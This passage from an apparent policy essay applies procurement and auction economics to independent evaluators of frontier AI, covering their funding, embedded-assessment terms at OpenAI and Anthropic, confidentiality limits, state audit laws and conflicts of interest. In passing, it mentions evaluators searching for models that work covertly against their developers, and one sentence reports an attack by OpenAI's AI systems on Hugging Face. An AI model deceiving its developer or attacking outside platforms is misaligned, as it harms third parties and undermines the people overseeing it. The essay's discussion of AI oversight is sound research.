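The number of sellers also matters when governments buy medicines. In *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2021), Dubois, Lefouili and Straub used several years of sales data on forty important drugs in seven countries with different purchasing systems. They found that centralised public purchasing led to much lower prices, but the reduction was smaller where fewer firms supplied the drug. A central buyer gets its discount largely by making sellers compete, which it can't do with a single seller.

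The pentavalent vaccine, which protects children against five diseases, shows the same pattern over time. UNICEF buys it for poorer countries with money from Gavi, an international vaccine fund. In the early 2000s the only supplier charged about $3.50 a dose. In 2016 UNICEF placed orders with six suppliers at an average of $0.84. Large, fairly predictable demand helped attract those suppliers, so in this case pooling seems to have been good for both the price and the number of firms. But the market was also growing and manufacturers were learning to make the vaccine more cheaply, and nobody can say what would have happened if each country had bought alone.

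Critics of bulk purchasing often point to the United States, where the government buys about half of all childhood vaccines and most vaccines have only one or a few makers. *Vaccine Supply: Effects of Regulation and Competition* (Danzon and Pereira, 2011) tested whether government purchasing drove makers out by analysing when firms stopped selling particular vaccines. High fixed costs, together with competition on price and quality, helped to explain the exits. Government purchasing had no significant effect, possibly because higher sales volumes offset lower prices. The flu vaccine market had also lost most of its makers, although private buyers made most of the purchases.

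This is the most direct evidence on whether a large buyer drives out firms with high fixed costs, and it gives the critics little support. But it does not show that every kind of pooled tender is harmless. An American vaccine maker that lost some government business could usually still sell to private doctors, while a firm that loses a national tender with one winner may have almost no other buyers.

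China has run tenders of that kind. In late 2018 it asked for bids on 31 drugs for public hospitals in 11 cities, and promised the single winner for each drug 60% to 70% of the hospitals' usual volume. Losing firms had to compete for the remaining 30% to 40%. China found winners for 25 of the drugs, at prices 52% lower on average. When the government extended the scheme to most of the country a year later, it allowed up to three winners per drug, which reduced the harm from losing and protected hospitals if one factory stopped production.

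UNICEF splits its orders for a similar reason and often signs multi-year agreements. These usually give the supplier a forecast rather than a binding order, so the supplier still bears the risk that countries will want fewer doses than forecast. A supplier that has to build a factory may need a stronger commitment.

Donors made such a promise for the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against pneumonia and meningitis (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, *Advance Market Commitments*, 2020). They pledged $1.5 billion to supplement the price manufacturers received for their early sales. To qualify, a manufacturer had to commit to supplying a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. Its share of the money was proportional to the number of doses it promised. Two large firms signed up in 2010, and a third joined ten years later. The supplement rewarded firms for building capacity,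 but they still had to sell the vaccine to earn it, so Gavi added a minimum guarantee for part of the first three years' doses. An evaluator with a permanent staff would probably value that guarantee most.

### Steadier work and larger losses

Firms that won tenders for English council audits had very secure volumes of work, because the law requires an audit every year and each winner had a known share for five years. Yet firms still stayed away. Machin and colleagues interviewed four that had not bid or had not won, and they complained of bad publicity, poorly kept council accounts, slow payment for extra work, and having no right to resign from an audit. One said that "no acceptable price was high enough". Nobody is reported to have complained of too little work. Guaranteed volume is therefore not enough to keep firms in a market if each contract is likely to lose money or damage their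 reputation.

In 2017 the buyer had more bargaining power, and price competition left suppliers little margin to absorb the rise in costs. By 2022 the suppliers had more bargaining power, because there were too few auditors for the work. Pooling steadied demand in both rounds, but that benefit was small compared with the changes in price and risk. This is a judgement based on two tenders and a set of interviews. Too few bodies bought audits outside the scheme to allow a useful comparison of delays.

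KPMG's experience shows how pooling can make a firm lose more work with each failed bid. When it won nothing in 2017, it lost access to 98% of the eligible bodies for five years. It could withstand this because it has about 16,000 employees in Britain and also audits hospitals, central government and companies, and it later returned with a team of 100. A biology evaluator with a dozen staff and no other clients would probably have closed. The recent extension makes the wait even longer, and a firm that missed out in 2022 may get no substantial share of this work until the 2030/31 audits. PSAA can hold small extra tenders in between, which helps a little.

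One firm suggested to Machin and colleagues that PSAA should tender a third of the audits every two years, so that a small firm could grow gradually. Suppose a firm has an even chance of winning each tender. With one tender every five years, it has a 50% chance of going five years without work. If a third of the work were tendered every two years on six-year contracts, the firm would have no work only after losing three tenders in a row, which has a 12.5% chance if the results are independent. Machin and colleagues note that the change would probably require new legislation and would mean more bidding for everyone. Each win would also bring less work, so a third of the pool would have to cover a firm's fixed costs.

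## Who pays for outside evaluation of frontier AI, and whether the exposure problem exists there

Several of the best-known evaluators of frontier AI take no money from the companies whose models they test. Bus operators, caterers, road builders and the firms that audit English councils, by contrast, depend on their customers for income. A year with few contracts would leave these evaluators with less work but might not reduce their income, so it is unclear whether they have an exposure problem.

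### 519 evaluations in 75 system cards

When developers release a frontier model, they usually publish a "system card" that describes the model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards with the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 that were not, or roughly two per card.

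The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' model and system cards, and some are funded by developers whose models they help evaluate. A small group of charitable, corporate and government funders repeatedly supports these evaluators. The funding is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

The recurring names fit the exposure problem, because an evaluator with high fixed costs would want several developers as clients. They fit other possible explanations equally well, such as few organisations being able to do the work or developers preferring evaluators that a rival has already used.

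The study cannot separate these explanations because it counts evaluations, not the money paid for them, so an afternoon of tests counts the same as four months of work inside a company. Its data also depend on which evaluations developers choose to cite and how much evaluators and funders disclose about who pays. A firm that looked for work and found none would not appear in any system card, yet such firms would suffer most of the harm from the exposure problem.

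### How evaluators pay their staff

METR, a non-profit that measures how far AI models can work unaided, is funded mainly by donations. Its donors include foundations, private individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI in the EU, on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems.

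Money does not seem to be METR's main difficulty now. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months (METR, *Updates*). Two years earlier, it had been promised about $17 million through a large joint grant (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). METR's website names 27 technical staff, so the new commitments come to about $2.6 million per person.

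This income depends very little on how many evaluations METR does for developers. Between March and November 2026, METR published eight pieces of work on named developers' models or safety practices, six about Anthropic and two about OpenAI. If it had published only four, its donors' existing commitments would presumably have covered the same payroll.

Transluce, another non-profit, has a similar arrangement for a six-week pilot inside OpenAI that begins in December 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment. OpenAI will cover computing and provide devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI therefore pays most of the extra costs of the pilot, but Transluce has to fund its staff's wages from other sources. In a normal contract, the fee would also help cover the permanent payroll.

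Transluce, METR and Apollo Research are three of the four outside groups in the pilot, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026. Apollo, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is two person-years of work. Apollo also offers a product called Watcher. If enough ordinary businesses bought such a product, the revenue could help pay specialists between evaluations, although they might then spend much of their time on the product.

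The fourth group, Goodfire, is a company that analyses what happens inside models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that can refuse such an offer is unlikely to close because it missed one evaluation contract. But a successful specialised firm can still leave the market for outside evaluation by being bought. Had Goodfire accepted, its staff would have kept their jobs, but OpenAI would have had one fewer independent assessor to choose from.

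Goodfire's role at OpenAI also differs from an audit because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. A company doing such work can earn money from a developer's research budget as well as its budget for outside checks.

Accenture has far more money than any of these groups. It will evaluate Anthropic's models through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, Accenture's share would be at least $200 million a year. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it would prefer pooled or government funding if either existed, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic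 is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so the two companies have more at stake in their relationship than the evaluation fee.

Established contractors can also treat frontier AI as one line of business among many. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. If no frontier developer hired the firm, its testers could presumably work on other customers' systems.

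Smaller organisations can sometimes do the same. The research group Epoch AI builds mathematics tests for AI models, and its *Support us* page lists paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as for investment firms, the European AI Office and METR. Its skills in measuring AI and forecasting AI progress are useful to a bank or a ministry. A laboratory biologist who tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has fewer other customers.

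SecureBio is probably the real organisation most like the biology evaluator in the earlier invented example. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists it as one of the company's evaluators, along with METR and Accenture. A breakdown of how much of its income comes from donors and how much from developers would be an unusually good test of whether the exposure problem affects specialised firms today.

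Donors sometimes pay for evaluations even when the user is a government. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable gifts, reports granting Apart Research $200,000 for a team to spend six months testing whether models manipulate people. The European AI Office needed the results before new enforcement powers took effect. Founders Pledge also funded related work by the research group FAR.AI. A firm that hoped to sell the same tests to the AI Office would have been competing with a supplier that didn't charge the office.

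### New demand from the accord and the states

In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators but at first had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January 2027, when the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

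Six developers hiring auditors in the same month may produce less new work for evaluators than their number suggests. Their pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which an auditor must finish. OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz, has presented its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic already works with three evaluators. New demand could therefore be limited to the other four companies, each of which could meet the pledge by hiring one large consultancy.

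The shared deadline also makes it harder for evaluators to plan. If the contracts came up one after another, a biology specialist could see whether it won the first before deciding how many people to hire for the rest. Because six companies choose evaluators at about the same time, the specialist has to decide how much work to seek before it knows how much it will get.

State laws could create more lasting demand, but most passed so far do not require anyone to buy an audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the laws enacted by October 2026.

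| Law | Passed in 2026 | Main provision | Must developers buy an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | July | Yearly independent audits covering catastrophic risks at large frontier developers | Yes, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | September | State approval for evaluators that show expertise, independence and documented methods | No |
| California AB 1405 | September | A public register of AI auditors by 2029 | No |
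| Connecticut HB 5222 | May | A pilot with up to five approved evaluators | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | April | A study of whether the state should use such evaluators | No |

Connecticut encourages outside evaluation without requiring it. A company whose system passes an approved evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. The resulting demand for evaluation will depend on how often companies expect to be sued and how much weight courts give to the evidence.

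California's laws may raise evaluators' fixed costs before bringing them any revenue. Once the state's register is in place, only those on it may offer or conduct AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An evaluator must spend time registering however many audits it wins. If other states set up registers with different rules, a small firm would have to repeat much of that work, while a large consultancy could leave it to a compliance department.

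The Illinois law creates firmer demand, but its audits do not begin until 2028. A small biology evaluator that wants to be ready by then has to hire and train people during 2027, when no developer is yet obliged to pay for their work. It will have sunk much of its fixed cost before the contracts appear, without knowing how many of the first audits it will win.

Illinois also requires auditors to be financially independent of frontier developers, and Anthropic similarly thinks that an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Depending on how officials interpret Illinois's requirement, a specialised firm could find it difficult to support itself on audit fees alone. With six developers paying equal fees, it would get 17% of its income from each, and with three it would get a third from each. The fewer contracts a firm wins, the more it depends on each client, so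 winning too few could threaten its independence as well as its income.

A legal duty to buy audits does not guarantee that anyone will buy them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent bias audit no more than a year old and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports a check of 391 employers that found only 18 published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to fall under the law, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or is exempt.

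Enforcement did little to change this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had received two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. An audit firm that had hired staff in 2023 to serve thousands of employers would have been badly short of work.

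Illinois should find it easier than New York City to notice a missing audit, because it has to watch only a handful of well-known companies rather than a very large number of employers using little-known software. Even so, a developer could dispute whether it counts as "large", or buy the smallest audit that satisfies the law. New York's experience gives evaluators good reason not to hire staff because of a statute alone.

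### Does the exposure problem apply?

The exposure problem arises only when a firm is not certain which contracts it will win, agrees prices before it finds out, has costs that can be spread across several contracts, and has income that depends on those contracts. Evaluators of frontier AI vary widely in how far they meet these conditions.

Evaluators compete to be chosen. Curi describes a race among them in September 2026, when some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading companies. They seem to compete mostly on expertise and trust. There is no sign that OpenAI's four assessors undercut one another, and each is studying a different subject. Apollo is looking for models that work covertly against their developer, METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest recent training run, Transluce is reviewing the company's own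 alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying the models' internal workings.

Anthropic once ran an open call for proposals for new safety tests, which was closer to a competition. The Stack reported that successful applicants would develop a pilot over a few weeks, after which Anthropic would either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. An applicant that built a costly test for the pilot risked having no buyer, though it could have offered the test to other developers.

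An evaluator can have an exposure problem even though this market lacks formal tenders. If it negotiates privately with OpenAI in March, it must name a price before it knows whether Google will hire it in May. Without formal tenders, however, nobody can accept a package bid covering several developers.

Evaluators commonly commit to a price early, but that price is currently often zero. Transluce worked unpaid for six weeks, so it had no fee to set too low in the hope of winning other contracts. It may still be making a similar bet over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. The unpaid work is easier to justify if that project goes ahead. If it does not, Transluce will have lost staff time, like a bidder in Krishna and Rosenthal's model who wins only the first of two objects, though it will still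 have learnt something and published a report.

Evaluators most clearly meet the condition of shared fixed costs, since their staff, tests and security all serve more than one client. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets needs good defences even in months when it isn't testing any models. METR's *Updates* report two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

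Embedded evaluation may reduce this sharing. Apollo's six staff will spend four months working within OpenAI, so they can hardly evaluate another developer's models at the same time. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and will provide their devices. What an embedded team learns about one developer's systems and staff may be of little use at the next. If developers move from short tests to long placements, more of an evaluator's costs will be specific to one client. A package covering several developers would then save less, and a long commitment from each client would matter more to a firm than having many clients.

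The final condition is that the firm's income depends on contracts. METR does not meet it, and neither does Transluce in its OpenAI pilot. Accenture and Booz Allen do, but their other business protects them. Goodfire and Apollo have a technology or a product to sell. The firm at risk according to auction theory would be small and specialised, depend on developers' fees, and have no product, large parent or donor. None of the best-known evaluators clearly fits that description.

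This is weaker evidence against the exposure problem than it may appear. Firms of that kind might be rare because founders saw only half a dozen possible clients and decided not to start one. Some existing evaluators may have begun by charging fees, then turned to donors or software sales after a bad year. If so, the exposure problem has shaped the market, but a survey of existing evaluators would find few suffering from it because the vulnerable firms never started or found other income.

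Free evaluation may also explain the missing firms. When METR tests a developer's models without charging, a commercial rival has to persuade the developer to pay for similar tests. Government institutes add to this competition. Some national governments evaluate frontier systems, as Brundage and colleagues note, and an international network of government institutes formed in 2024 partly to carry out joint tests. Bundling contracts would do little for a firm whose main problem is competing with free tests.

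### Losing a donor

The main risk for an evaluator that depends on donations is that a funder changes its mind. Redwood Research, a non-profit that tests safety methods for AI systems, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and kept paying its researchers, but its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years.

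A single year's revenue can make the danger look greater than it is, because donors may give several years' money at once. At its 2024 rate of spending, Redwood could have continued for a little over two years on its remaining assets, whereas the firm in the earlier example had reserves equal to only half a year's fixed costs. Even so, bundling evaluation contracts would not have made up for the loss unless developers were also willing to pay for the work that donors had been supporting.

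An evaluator is less likely to lose most of its funding if it has several independent donors rather than one. Suppose an evaluator has fixed annual costs, and each donor has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If one donor covers all the costs, the evaluator has a 10% chance of losing everything. If four donors pay a quarter each and decide independently, the chance of losing at least one rises to about a third, but the chance of losing half the money or more is only about 5%. If all four follow the same adviser and so leave together, the chance of losing everything is again 10%.

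*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that evaluators' funding is highly concentrated, so the last case may be the most realistic for the field as a whole. A funder that supports five evaluators and changes its priorities can put all five in financial difficulty in the same year. METR has reduced this risk by drawing on many donors, and FAR.AI also has several, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Smaller evaluators may find it harder to attract as many.

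Donations can also protect firms that charge fees. In the earlier example, a firm needed three of six contracts to cover a fixed cost of 4, and with single contracts its chance of a loss was 34.4%. If a donor pays 1 of the 4, the firm needs only two contracts, and the chance falls to 10.9%. With a grant of 2.5 it needs only one, and the chance is 1.6%. The best grouping of the contracts only reduced the chance to 25%. Regrouping contracts can in principle be free, while somebody has to fund a grant, but a modest grant towards permanent staff costs appears to protect a specialised firm better than bundling does. Developers could provide the same protection through a minimum guarantee.

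However, donors and developers want different things from an evaluator. A foundation may care about a new method or a striking public finding, and lose interest in paying for routine biology tests several times a year. Someone has to pay for those tests if every new model is to have one. Fees suit repetitive work better than grants do, so the exposure problem could become more important if evaluation becomes a regular requirement, as Illinois intends.

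### Access and staff

Many people in the field think access matters more than revenue. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. Even an evaluator with a large endowment can't test an unreleased model without access to it. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on finished models could not have caught some recent incidents. One of its examples is the attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which such tests would have missed because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

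Access remains limited even for groups OpenAI has invited in. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Neither objection is about money. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

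METR's record gives this view some support. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists five reports on the capabilities of new models that METR produced in partnership with developers between April 2025 and September 2026, four with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. That is fewer than one every three months, even though METR has ample funds. Developers' release dates and willingness to cooperate probably set this pace. METR may also have chosen to do fewer of these reports, because it took on several longer reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and of both companies' monitoring systems in the same period.

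An evaluator that takes no fees needs access from developers much as an ordinary firm needs contracts. It pays for staff and tests in advance, and that spending is worthwhile only if enough developers cooperate. If only one does, the evaluator can still cover its costs, but its donors will have paid for a team that had no unreleased models to test for much of the year. A joint agreement in which several developers granted access on the same terms would reduce this risk, even if the developers paid nothing.

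The supply of skilled staff is the other possible limit. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues found specialised evaluation organisations only in the United States and the United Kingdom. People also move between frontier companies and evaluators; Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently left for METR.

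Revenue and staff are hard to separate, because an evaluator with more money can offer higher salaries. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR credited its successful hiring that year to generous donors and strong interest from candidates. Money can therefore relieve the shortage for one organisation, but not for all of them at once if the supply of people with the right skills is limited. If Accenture spends its planned $1 billion well, the money will pay for training as well as recruitment. But training takes time, and in the next year or two the consultancy may hire people who would otherwise have worked for a specialised firm.

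English councils had a similar problem when audit firms hired staff from one another and higher fees did not get audits finished on time. If AI evaluators are already short of people, pooling developers' contracts would give them steadier work without increasing how many tests they could run. A shortage could also raise their costs, because a biology specialist who can choose between METR, Accenture and a developer's own safety team will be expensive to keep. A firm with higher fixed costs needs more contracts to survive.

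## What evaluation contracts show about confidentiality, access and reputation

A bus operator can run several routes from one depot, and a road firm can supply several jobs from one asphalt plant. Their contracts usually come from a single public buyer, which has no reason to keep the crews on different contracts apart. AI developers, however, are rivals, and they worry that an evaluator will carry what it learns at one company to the next. Their precautions limit how far an evaluator can spread its costs over several clients.

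### Terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

In embedded evaluation, outside staff work inside a developer and use some of its internal systems. Transluce has published unusually full terms for its six-week pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI must approve every member of the team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. The team can test a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the reasoning the models write before they answer. The team can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

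Transluce controls the content of its report, with two limits. OpenAI sees the report before release and can redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish any results about internal-only models. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the same committee.

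Apollo Research has similar terms for its four-month pilot. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. According to NPR, if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

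METR has wider access at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They have roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic's terms for publication. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

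Both arrangements give evaluators more freedom than the contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which required OpenAI's written approval before an evaluator published anything and kept the contract terms confidential. Some evaluators still work under stricter rules than METR does. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges approving reports from new evaluators. A young specialised firm, which most needs published work to build its reputation, may therefore have less control over what it publishes.

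### Evidence that a rival could use

Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier pace, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

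Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential material that might help competitors move faster. It could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is broader than the categories it announced in October. The work had begun two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference.

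METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so the redactions don't show that Anthropic suppressed an awkward result. They still matter because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

Some conflict of this kind is probably unavoidable, because an evaluator measuring a developer's rate of progress has to learn what makes it fast, which competitors also want to know. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person familiar with past dealings who described arguments over information that was both valuable property and relevant to a model's risk. The problem should be milder for a firm that tests finished models. Whether a model can help a novice make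 a pathogen reveals little about how the developer trained it, although the details might help an attacker.

Road authorities and bus passengers can judge for themselves whether a contractor did the work properly. Developers that paid jointly for evaluations could not see the best evidence behind some of the reports, because it would belong to a competitor. They would have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so an evaluator's reputation would matter more than a road builder's.

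### Keeping one client's secrets from another

METR has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is now due to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), while its other team works inside Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are each trusting METR with information that they would not want the other to have.

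According to Reuters, the companies fear that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals. By October, the measures under discussion included having employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. OpenAI has since included secure on-site work, conflict disclosures and cool-off periods in its protocols for the pilots. METR's work for both companies suggests that any ban on simultaneous work applies to individuals. A ban on whole organisations would limit a specialised firm to one embedded client at a time, so it could bid for a package covering several developers only if it worked for them in turn.

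A ban on individuals is still expensive. In the earlier invented example, a biology firm had a fixed cost of 4 a year, and each contract cost a further 1 to carry out. One contract therefore cost 5, while three cost 7, or 2.33 each. Suppose the team accounts for 3 of the fixed cost of 4, and every developer insists on a separate team. Three contracts then cost 13, or 4.33 each, so doing three instead of one saves only 0.67 per contract, down from 2.67. Each extra contract now adds 4 to the firm's costs, which is more than the old price of 2.5.

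The effect on the firm's risk depends on when it hires. Suppose the price rises to 4.5. If the firm can hire each team after winning a contract, it loses only 0.5 with one contract and breaks even with two. Separate teams then nearly remove the exposure problem, because the contracts share so little. But if the firm has to hire three teams in advance and wins two contracts, it loses 3. Hiring in advance seems the more realistic case while specialists are scarce, and a promise from each developer to pay for its own team would then protect the firm better than a bundle.

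Cooling-off periods raise costs even when the same people are allowed to work for several developers in turn. A team of six on four-month placements could complete three a year. With a two-month break after each placement, it could complete only two, and the payroll for each would rise from 24 person-months to 36. The team could use some of the break to write reports or build tests, but the developer whose confidential information the break protects would not necessarily pay for that time.

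An evaluator may also be unable to reuse a test for other clients. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, what an evaluator produces for OpenAI counts as confidential information. The evaluator may use it in research and teaching with OpenAI's approval, but not commercially. A biology firm that built a test during such a contract could therefore probably not sell it to Google. Information the firm already held is exempt, so the firm has a reason to build its tests before it has a client. More of its fixed costs would then be sunk, and package bids do little for a firm with sunk costs. Under one of the excerpts, confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the test may be too easy for current models. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and other contracts may be less restrictive.

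The restrictions also affect developers' employees. OpenAI has dismissed staff over accusations that they shared confidential information with METR. The dismissals are disputed and don't prove that anyone leaked anything, but they could make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators. Evaluators would then need more time to learn the same things, or would miss them.

Confidentiality makes it harder to share costs between developers, but an evaluator can still save money across several projects for the same developer. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of the company's models, and drew on non-public information from an earlier review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), some evidence also came from other collaborations with Anthropic. The autumn project produced two publications,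 because METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

This changes a conclusion from the evidence on roads and school meals, which suggested that evaluators would save more by combining work from several developers than by combining several kinds of work for one developer. That still seems right for tests of finished models, but for embedded work the larger saving may come from returning to the same developer year after year. A long contract with one client would allow that saving, but it would also make the evaluator more dependent on that client.

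### Losing every client at once

An evaluator that leaked one developer's secrets would give all the others a reason to end their contracts. A missed danger could do similar damage, because the other developers would wonder what the firm had missed in their models. Bus contracts differ because the buyer can usually take away one badly run route and leave the operator the rest.

Having more clients offers a firm little protection against a serious leak or oversight that drives them all away, and may make one more likely. Suppose each contract carries a 1% chance a year of such an incident. The yearly chance of losing every client is then 1% for a firm with one contract and 5.9% for a firm with six. A bundle that steadies the firm's income in ordinary years therefore also gives it more chances to make a fatal mistake. The firm can reduce the risk by spending more on security, but this raises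 its fixed costs, which it then needs more contracts to cover.

Nobody has good data on how often this happens to AI evaluators. METR does not seem to have lost any clients over its two security incidents in 2026, but a theft of Anthropic's training secrets would give clients much more reason to leave.

An evaluator's reputation can also suffer for reasons unrelated to its work. Curi reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. If several specialised firms share donors and former colleagues, a political campaign against one could hurt them all. Pooling contracts among those firms would not reduce this risk, but including firms with different backgrounds might.

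Evaluators can better protect their reputations if they have the right to explain what they could not examine. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. If a model that Apollo assessed later causes harm, Apollo can point to a published list of the questions it could not answer. If Apollo lacked that right, the public might blame it for missing evidence that OpenAI never showed it.

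The timing of publication can create a similar difficulty. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. Delay is sensible when a report would show attackers how to exploit a weakness. But if the weakness causes harm before the report appears, outsiders may ask why the evaluator kept quiet.

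### Whether repeat business softens findings

OpenAI promises that no payment depends on the result of an assessment, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract, continued access or a job. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the field's main standard for independence, does not adequately address these incentives. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, published the standard, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot.

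One question in AEF-1 is whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that METR could answer no in its autumn assessment of Anthropic, although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks itself, and he cites those disclosures. He also thinks the question should cover recent employment, as scientific journals' questions to authors do. One leading journal asks about interests from the previous 48 months.

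Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer, so a four-year rule might exclude much of a small evaluator's team from its most important contracts. Requiring disclosure and barring people from judging their recent employer would exclude fewer of them, but the firm would still need more staff to cover the same clients.

An assessor may also have a conflict of interest if one of the developer's competitors has invested in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the work on that ground alone. Bak-Coleman notes that the companies' announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The conflict is more serious than it might be in an ordinary procurement, because an assessor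 who sees the inside of OpenAI's models is better placed to help a rival.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not restrain Anthropic at all. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and the two groups have shared an office building. Gyges values METR's free use of the companies' models at millions of dollars. METR had only about 35 employees at the time, and Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank.

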